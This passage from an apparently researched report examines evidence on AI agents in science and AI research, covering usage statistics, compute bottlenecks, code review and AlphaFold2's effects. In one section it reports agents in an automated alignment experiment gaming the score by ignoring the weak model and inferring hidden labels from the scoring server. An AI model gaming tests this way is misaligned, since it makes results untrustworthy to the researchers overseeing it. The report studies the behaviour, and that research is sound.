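Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, so the agents could analyse the data but had often relied on what they already knew. This habit saves time on settled questions, but it is dangerous in research, where a surprising result may be the discovery. If prior knowledge is the cause, a model that has learned more biology could be more likely to disregard surprising evidence.

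### Do different models have different ideas?

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether using models from several companies widens the range of ideas. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the text of 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 biology papers. Each model proposed a new hypothesis ten times for each paper. They then used software to convert each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means two texts have the same representation, and lower values mean they have less in common.

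| Hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Different companies' models, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

In materials science, switching to another company's model thus moved the hypotheses only 24% of the way towards being as different as hypotheses for separate papers. In biology, it moved them 15% of the way. Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained. In materials science, sets averaged 2.9 distinct ideas when one model wrote all ten hypotheses and 3.6 when ten models wrote one each. In biology, the averages were 2.6 and 3.1.

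This is good evidence that adding models from a second or third company brings little variety when the question stays the same. It is weaker evidence that models have fewer ideas than people, because the experiment included no human group. Ten researchers given the same paper and told that each hypothesis must address a gap in it might also have converged. The measure also responds to shared subject matter, so two opposite predictions about the same material could score as similar. The experiment included small models such as GPT-5 Nano but none from the GPT-6 generation.

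Giving agents different instructions can produce more variety. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas reached different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data. On a dataset about immigration that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of people with different ideologies. But this variety is not necessarily useful, because the conclusions followed the beliefs assigned to the agents. A majority of human experts approved 78% of the reports, so reviewers could seldom tell which analysis to distrust.

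### Letting agents choose the question

The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, whose five papers received low marks for novelty, chose their own questions within an area that a person set in one or two sentences. The wording of those sentences seemed to strongly affect what the agents proposed. In development runs restricted to computer science, they mostly proposed studies of computer systems and AI tools. In one of these runs, 7 of 15 candidate questions concerned storage, compression and similar limits, much like those the instructions had placed on the agent. After the researcher removed the restriction and suggested societal problems and open data, 14 of the next 15 candidates were about societal problems. Other instructions also changed between runs, so the shift can't be attributed to the wording alone.

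In the five final runs, the agent listed recent technologies, looked for problems outside computer science that each might solve, and scored the resulting questions. It wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage. Four of the five questions it chose used AI-generated summaries of satellite images, and two relied on the same US inventory of wetlands, although no run had access to another's work. A second model criticised the five leading candidates in each run. Its comments improved the comparisons and measurements but never changed which question the agent chose.

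The procedure explains part of this convergence. It favoured questions that depended on a recent technology with public outputs and whose answers public data could confirm. Few technologies and datasets met these conditions, so the agent kept returning to the same ones. In one run, it dropped its second-highest-scoring question, about whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it could not get access to the software.

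### Are current agents built for discovery?

Bisht and colleagues present their experiment as part of a broader argument that today's agents can assist scientists but are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. They make an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can find errors within seconds. In other fields, they identify four obstacles that they think larger models and better scaffolds will not remove. Agents favour problems that are easy to measure, and their training data omit much of what laboratory scientists know. Training on human preferences pushes their ideas towards consensus, and benchmarks reward single correct predictions more than long investigations.

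The recent rise in scores weakens the part of the argument about reasoning. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. GPT-6 Astra now scores over 98% with a suitable scaffold, and at its highest setting it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Bisht and colleagues rely on Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that agents seldom revise their beliefs, but that study tested much older models. A stronger model could refute the claim by following reversed evidence in Zhang and Li's tasks with the gene names visible, and by solving nearly all of the 80 *Unsatz* systems. GPT-6 Astra still failed on 32 of them. ARC-AGI-3 is also easier than research in that its games have fixed rules and a definite goal.

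Robin used its first drug tests to choose the next candidates, and the yeast system at Chalmers revised its ideas after each experiment. These projects, which link agents to laboratories, show that Bisht and colleagues make too strong a claim when they write that current agents have no mechanism for using physical results to revise the computational models behind their predictions. But neither system had to discover that a trusted simulation was wrong. Bisht and colleagues give the example of a battery material that conducts much worse in the laboratory than a simulation predicted. A good scientist would ask what the simulation had left out, while an agent that only seeks high conductivity might discard the material.

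The claim about diversity is easy to retest. If ten runs of a new model produced eight distinct hypotheses where older models produced three, and laboratory tests supported as large a share of them as before, the obstacle would be gone. To show that preference training causes the convergence, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after that training, which the experiment with 12 models did not do.

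Greater intelligence would help less with knowledge that nobody has written down. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model trained partly on unpublished failed experiments outperformed experienced chemists at predicting how to make new vanadium selenite compounds. A stronger language model might infer some missing facts from chemical theory, but not that three laboratories abandoned a material last year. It would need access to their records, or enough laboratory time to repeat the failures. The 2016 result suggests that this obstacle comes largely from missing data, so laboratories could reduce it by sharing their failed experiments, even if models did not improve.

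No benchmark score can resolve the objection to benchmarks, because the objection is about the tests themselves. Albert and *Unsatz* partly address it by requiring a series of experiments and checking the resulting theory, but both still run entirely on computers.

The claim about problem selection is the hardest of the four to settle. An agent could refute it by repeatedly choosing questions that turn out to matter more than the ones experts would have chosen. A fair comparison would have agents and experts propose questions in the same field, give both sets equal funding, and hide who proposed each one. Judges would then have to wait several years to see which answers other scientists used.

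## Records of agent use inside AI companies

AI research uses agents more heavily than any other field, and its experiments run on computers, so an agent can finish one without waiting for cells to grow. If a shortage of researcher time has been limiting discovery, the benefits of relieving it should appear in AI research first. AI companies can also record agent hours, staff hours and computing power together. But they sell the agents they are assessing, and each chooses which figures to publish. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the field has no agreed measure of research automation and that each developer reports different statistics.

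### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal, though Fortune (2026) noted that this was by OpenAI's own metrics. By OpenAI's definition, an intern works on clearly specified research tasks that people give it, and some of these would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. That makes it a directed agent. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

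By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

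OpenAI sorted the agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, notably technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. That share could understate the agents' part in planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

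Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its office hours. Although anecdotal, this is some of the most useful evidence because it concerns work that people no longer had to do, which a count of agent hours does not measure.

Agents still need more help with longer tasks. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long each would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more complex tasks needed more human steering. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Because errors accumulate over a long project, an AI intern that can do several days' work may still need someone to check on it every day.

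### Why agent-workdays do not measure discovery

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures running time. Three agent-workdays make about 24 hours, so the average researcher has roughly one agent running day and night. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that the figure may sound like three additional researchers for each human one.

An hour of agent work counts the same whether the agent solves a problem or repeats a mistake. If a better model did in one hour what its predecessor did in four, the same research would take a quarter as many agent-workdays, so the figure would fall even though the agents had improved. Spending has a similar flaw. Researchers may also give cheap agents tasks that nobody would have thought worth a person's time, which raises the number of agent-workdays without adding much to what the company learns.

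The number of experiments is a closer measure of discovery. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase could reflect more chips as well as more help from agents. The count also doesn't measure how many experiments taught the researchers anything. A better measure would be how much the resulting models improved relative to the people, agents and chips involved. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

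### Code and judgement at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because other research has found that developers can overestimate such gains.

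Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues in the organisation's research *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that agents at least double what a researcher produces. The gain depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Suppose code has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of 1, output doubles (8^(1/3) = 2). With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to only about 1.4 times its old level (1/(1/24 + 2/3)).

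Anthropic also tests its models on a small research task with a fixed goal, to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic searched real research sessions for moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these 129 comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better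 only about 20% of the time.

The 64% is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do if it made every decision. If one decision in ten were a detour, the model's choice would be better only about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). The model might still be a useful adviser if the researcher could tell which suggestions to accept. That again requires expert judgement, although the improvement between models suggests that less of it may be needed in future.

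### Agents and people on the same problem

Neither company's usage records compare agents with people working on the same research problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) makes that comparison. Its premise is that researcher time limits progress in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, because the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

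Their problem was how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which makes mistakes. It resembles the problem that people would face in supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(result − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

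Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat data, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They chose their own methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their best score was 0.97, and the work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents worked many more hours than the two researchers, who spent 112 hours between them if they worked eight-hour days. At $150 an hour, the rate paid to human researchers in a related study, the researchers' time would have cost $16,800, close to what the agents cost. So on this problem, the agents achieved far more for a similar sum. But the researchers had only tuned earlier methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, so some of their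 success may have come from tuning their answers to the test.

Results on new data are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline for coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and found no significant improvement. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the result doesn't show whether the best method would work at that scale.

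The agents also found ways to cheat that no researcher had predicted. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Others worked out the hidden labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They also had to give each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the people had.

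Anthropic chose this problem because its single objective score made it unusually easy to automate. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. They spent far less time checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them, but this saving depended on the considerable effort people had already put into building a good test.

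A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used a larger group of human researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose ways to train models out of faults such as deception and flattery. On all seven faults for which people proposed ideas, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run.

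The comparison was again uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. For a fairer one, they ran 30 agent searches that started from a human idea and 30 that did not. The two groups performed about equally well, so expert guidance on where to start added little for problems with good benchmarks, though people had still chosen the faults and the benchmarks.

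### Computing power as the next constraint

Once agents can write the code and run the experiments, AI research may instead be limited by a shortage of chips, which both the experiments and the agents need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments, for running agents and for training new models among the possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and data.

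A change at OpenAI in August 2026 is weak evidence that chips were scarce there. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. The evidence is weak because a company that has already paid for its chips will use them even for experiments of little value.

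Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Earlier discussions had borrowed figures from other industries, such as the 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing cited in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Whitfill and Wu instead used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

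They inferred the elasticity from what the companies bought, using the equation

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r).

If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises costs will use 2^σ times as much research computing per employee, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing and staff. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means about six times as much. At that elasticity, a fixed number of chips would not cap research output.

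The second specification allows for the growth of AI models. A technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it near the scale of the largest models, known as the frontier. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with the number of frontier-scale experiments it can pay for:

E = x × K/T.

T is the computing power used to train the company's models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If a run a thousandth the size of a full run is just as informative, x is 1,000. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers, human or artificial, add nothing unless the company can also run more frontier experiments.

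The two results differ because computing became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of computing halves while a frontier training run comes to need ten times as much of it, each frontier experiment costs five times as much. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If the relevant input is computing power, they were buying more of it as its price fell, which suggests substitution. If the relevant input is frontier experiments, they were spending more on them as their price rose, which suggests the companies could not do without them.

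### Why the data cannot settle it

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research computing for every three on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes K/T at one-third, so the number of frontier experiments can change only if x changes. They acknowledge that the assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong.

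The algebra shows how much this matters. If K is T/3, then

ln(K/H) = ln T − ln 3 − ln H.

The second regression holds T fixed, so an estimate near zero means only that, for a given amount of training computing, staff numbers hardly varied with the price of labour relative to computing. This is much weaker evidence than a record of how many large experiments each company ran.

The first specification has problems too. If it were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This check is itself unreliable, because research compute was calculated from training compute. The staff counts include people who do no research, and some wages come from job advertisements. The data also end before agents did much research, so they cannot show what happens when research labour grows a hundredfold while the supply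 of chips does not.

Companies could resolve much of this by releasing yearly figures for research computing. A better test would be to randomly give teams either more chips or a larger budget for agents, then compare what each group discovered.

Agents might also find ways around a shortage of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests they could extrapolate better from small experiments, design experiments that need less computing, and find methods that depend less on computing. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, better extrapolation would raise x. But some advances are hard to spot at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing but relatively small ones when it uses little.

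### What happened when coding became faster

There is more data on software development than on AI research, and the two involve a similar sequence of steps. Developers write code, check it and release it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

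| Measure of output | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into shared code) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between that work and what AI produces. With that elasticity, eight times as much code would raise a researcher's output by only about 14% in the earlier example, where code had a weight of one-third. Research may well have a different elasticity.

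The gains shrank further once the software reached users. More new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed the work of 802 developers at a single company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with AI. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He, Agarwal and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to other developers in the same months, and attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to the tools. The rest of the rise occurred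 across all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
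| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Anthropic also reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and that every proposed change now goes through an automated reviewer. In a test on past incidents, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which go further and forbid human review of code.

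At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This suggests that the company relieved its shortage of reviewers without a sudden fall in quality, although the measure is crude and misses many defects and future maintenance problems. Research groups could also hand more of their checking to AI, but they would be less likely to notice a mistake. Faulty software often crashes or draws complaints from users, whereas a false finding can stay in the literature for years before anyone tries to repeat the experiment.

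## Large-scale records of AI use and scientific output

Company records cover only a few organisations and mostly concern software, whereas publication databases cover whole fields over decades. Economists can therefore use these databases to compare research before and after an AI tool was introduced. The clearest case is in protein biology, where one expensive research step suddenly became almost free.

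### What happened when protein structures became cheap

A protein's three-dimensional shape affects what it does in a cell and which drugs can bind to it. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. After five decades, biologists had published only about 130,000 different structures, fewer than one for every thousand proteins whose sequence they knew. In July 2021 Google DeepMind posted AlphaFold2's predicted structures for about 365,000 proteins, and a year later the total had passed 200 million. AlphaFold2 does a single task and people decide what to do with the result, so it is not an agent. This makes its effects easier to trace, because it is clear which step became faster and cheaper, and when.

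Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found little sign that AlphaFold2's predictions had replaced laboratory work. Until early 2024, when their data end, biologists kept submitting structures to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at about the same rate as before AlphaFold2's release. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* kept publishing these structures at similar rates, and biologists did not turn noticeably towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. Over 60% of the latest structures came from data that biologists had collected after the release, so they were not just finishing old projects.

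Some specialists may prefer the work they trained for, but the predictions also have limitations. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold2 also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a biologist may want to know how the shape changes when a drug binds.

The predictions did change how biologists ran their experiments. Most used X-ray crystallography, which yields a pattern of scattered X-rays that they have to convert into the protein's shape. The conversion is easier when they start from the structure of a similar protein. Among proteins with no similar structure in the archive, the share solved this way rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half, because a prediction could now serve as the starting point. The total number of structures hardly changed, so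 the conversion was probably not the main limit on output, though some laboratories may have used the saved time to attempt harder proteins.

### Proteins with and without earlier structures

To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein used a curated database of about 547,000 proteins. Around 8% already had an experimental structure before the release, so a prediction told researchers little that was new. For the rest, it was often the first structural information available. If structures had been holding research back, papers about this second group should have grown faster after 2021. Hill and Stein left out papers that reported structures and calculated

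relative change = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1,

where "solved" and "unsolved" stand for the number of papers about each group. If papers about unsolved proteins rise from 100 to 132 and papers about solved ones from 100 to 110, the relative change is 1.32/1.10 − 1, or 20%. The calculation uses growth rates because solved proteins already had 9 to 18 times as many papers each. Before the release, the two groups had grown at similar rates, which makes the comparison more credible.

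| Kind of research | Change after AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures, all proteins | Almost none |
| Other basic research, unsolved relative to solved proteins | Up 16% to 25% on average, and 35% to 40% by 2024 |
| Published tests of possible drugs, unsolved relative to solved proteins | No clear change |

In one example of the basic research, Andrea Pauli's laboratory used AlphaFold2 to study how Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, recognises sperm. The team already knew that Bouncer was essential for fertilisation. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein nobody had linked to reproduction, which led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognise Bouncer. Further experiments supported this proposal.

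The 15% to 40% increase in Hill and Stein's summary is for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones, so it may include research that moved from one group to the other. Solved proteins were few but much better studied, so the two groups began with roughly equal numbers of papers. If 9% of the papers on solved proteins had instead been about unsolved ones, the comparison would show a 20% rise (1.09/0.91) without any additional research. The change is also hard to trace to AlphaFold2 through individual papers. In 2024, papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite it than papers on solved ones, but only about 2% of all the protein papers did. Many researchers probably use the predictions without citing them.

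The lack of growth in drug tests is less certain, because the estimate is noisy and companies never publish many of their tests. Hill and Stein think it more likely that drug developers first need to know what a protein does and whether it contributes to a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals, than that biologists had already solved the proteins most useful for medicine. A US government programme estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Papers linking unsolved proteins to disease have increased sharply, so drug tests may follow.

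A lack of known protein structures therefore seems to have limited some basic research, but supplying them was not enough to start more drug development. That work is probably now limited by experiments on what the proteins do. These data cannot show whether those experiments are short of researchers or just take a long time. A predicted structure saves both expert labour and time on costly instruments, so AlphaFold2's success doesn't show which of the two had been scarce.

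### Did AlphaFold2 broaden the search?

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For proteins predicted with high confidence over their full length, they estimate that AlphaFold2 raised the number of experimental structures by 41%, and the number of follow-up structures for already solved proteins by 64%. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not increase, and most of these were for close relatives of solved ones. Biologists produced more structures of proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, but fewer from new families.

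These results can fit with Hill and Stein's. The total could stay flat despite a rise among well-predicted proteins if other proteins received less attention. The studies also count different things, since researchers can write more about what an unsolved protein does without determining its structure. Mohnen and Gans worry that future AI systems, which will be trained on data from today's experiments, may remain weak in areas where biologists have done few experiments.

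Google DeepMind (2025) gives a more favourable account. It cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, in which AlphaFold2 users submitted over 40% more novel structures, which were also less similar to known ones. But these researchers had chosen to use the tool, and may already have been more adventurous. In *AI and science are colliding*, the Innovation Growth Lab describes AlphaFold2's effect on patents and clinical articles as moderate and mixed, and often no larger than that of other advances in structural biology.

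### Scientists who use AI publish more

Few AI tools arrive as suddenly as AlphaFold2, so most studies compare scientists who use AI with those who don't. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later published. They trained a language model to recognise AI methods from titles and abstracts and applied it to 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75%. Most of the methods were older, such as programs that classify images or sort data into groups. The study includes some recent work with language models but does not examine research agents separately.

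Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. Junior scientists who used AI also led their first project 1.37 years sooner. These figures measure career progress and attention, not how many findings were true or important.

They also don't measure the effect of giving a scientist AI, because productive scientists are more likely to become AI users. Suppose 90% of scientists publish 5 papers over a career and 10% publish 50, every paper has the same 0.75% chance of using AI, and AI has no effect on output. A scientist with 5 papers has about a 4% chance of ever using AI, and one with 50 has about a 31% chance. Scientists with at least one AI paper would then average about 27 papers, more than three times the average of about 8 for the rest.

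Money may matter too. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) found that 15.9% of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health in fiscal 2025 involved AI, and that their average award was 13.4% larger. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, and the advantage remained. That removes some of the bias, but such scientists can still differ in ambition, access to data and later funding. Hao and colleagues concede that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

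Their other main result is that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They converted papers into numbers that represent their meaning, as Bisht and colleagues did with hypotheses, and measured how widely samples of papers spread out. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so science as a whole may have stayed just as broad.

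The most likely reason for the clustering is that AI works best where data are plentiful. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data helped to explain where scientists adopted AI, while a topic's popularity and funding priority hardly did. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were 16 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for novel combinations of earlier knowledge. This is compatible with clustering, because papers can combine ideas in new ways and still draw on the same few datasets.

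### AI projects with more people

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, examined funded and rejected proposals to a large international funding agency, along with their budgets and later publications. Proposals that used AI had larger teams, planned a wider set of tasks and allocated more of their budgets to people. If AI mainly replaced researchers' labour, these projects should have needed fewer people. Their short-run results were only modestly better, and the gains were concentrated among the most successful projects. The study covers many kinds of AI and treats the benefits of language models largely as a future possibility. It measures outcomes by publications, so it cannot show whether the extra tasks led to more discoveries.

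Other studies find that teams using AI are smaller. In Hao and colleagues' data, AI papers had 1.33 fewer authors on average, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) similarly links AI-assisted writing to smaller and younger teams. But author lists leave out many people who work on a project, notably research assistants.

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, counted research assistants in economics, where authors usually thank them by name. Fourie compared working papers by the same economist with and without a statement that AI had been used. Papers with a statement credited 0.548 more assistants than papers without one, which credited 0.83 on average. They were also about a tenth longer, mostly because of their appendices. The whole difference in assistants came from papers that used AI for work such as coding and data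 preparation, and there was no difference for papers that used it only for writing.

Fourie's explanation is that AI makes each piece of work take less time, so economists take on more of it. Suppose preparing a dataset takes an assistant 20 hours, or 10 with AI. An economist who would have used two datasets may now use five, and the assistant's hours rise from 40 to 50. If this explanation is right, economists had more analyses in mind than they had time to run, as the first version of the claim about researcher time predicts. But longer appendices may add little to a paper's findings.

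Economists may also disclose AI mainly on their biggest projects, or write fuller acknowledgements in some papers than in others. Only 468 of the 7,243 papers in the comparison disclosed any AI use, and acknowledgements don't show how many hours an assistant worked. Trends over time do rule out a sudden collapse in the use of research assistants. At universities, central banks and similar institutions, the share of papers crediting one stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while AI disclosure rose from zero to about one paper in six. The disclosures cover language models used for many tasks, and Fourie does not separate agents from chatbots.

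### Language models and the number of papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts and used the differences in wording to detect AI-assisted text. Authors' output rose after their first detected paper, by 36% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law). These figures cover papers written with early chatbots, before agents could carry out projects.

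Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) that the way the study dates adoption can by itself produce an apparent rise in output. Suppose an author always writes four papers a year, and the detector flags one in four. The period before the first flagged paper contains only unflagged papers, so the author appears to write three a year. Afterwards all four are counted, so output seems to rise by a third. Renault and colleagues obtained similar increases when they flagged papers at random, and even in data from before ChatGPT.

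In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues report that the link persists under other methods and that they found no such link in data from before ChatGPT using the same tests. They also point out that they had warned against treating the size of the increase as an effect of AI. Some real gain is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

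Differences between authors suggest that writing in English had been taking up researchers' time. Estimated increases were 43% to 89% for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. But this gap could be partly an artefact, because the false rise is larger for groups whose papers the detector flags more often.

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined quality, using publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Polished prose is no longer a sign of careful work, although the findings do not mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. Editors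 who used polish to decide which papers deserved attention now have to read more closely, which adds to the demand for expert time.

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked US federal grants that began in 2023 and 2024. Signs of language-model use were not significantly associated with the number of publications from National Science Foundation grants. For National Institutes of Health grants, they were associated with more publications, but this increase mostly disappeared among highly cited papers. These results are provisional because important work can take longer than one or two years to appear and attract citations.

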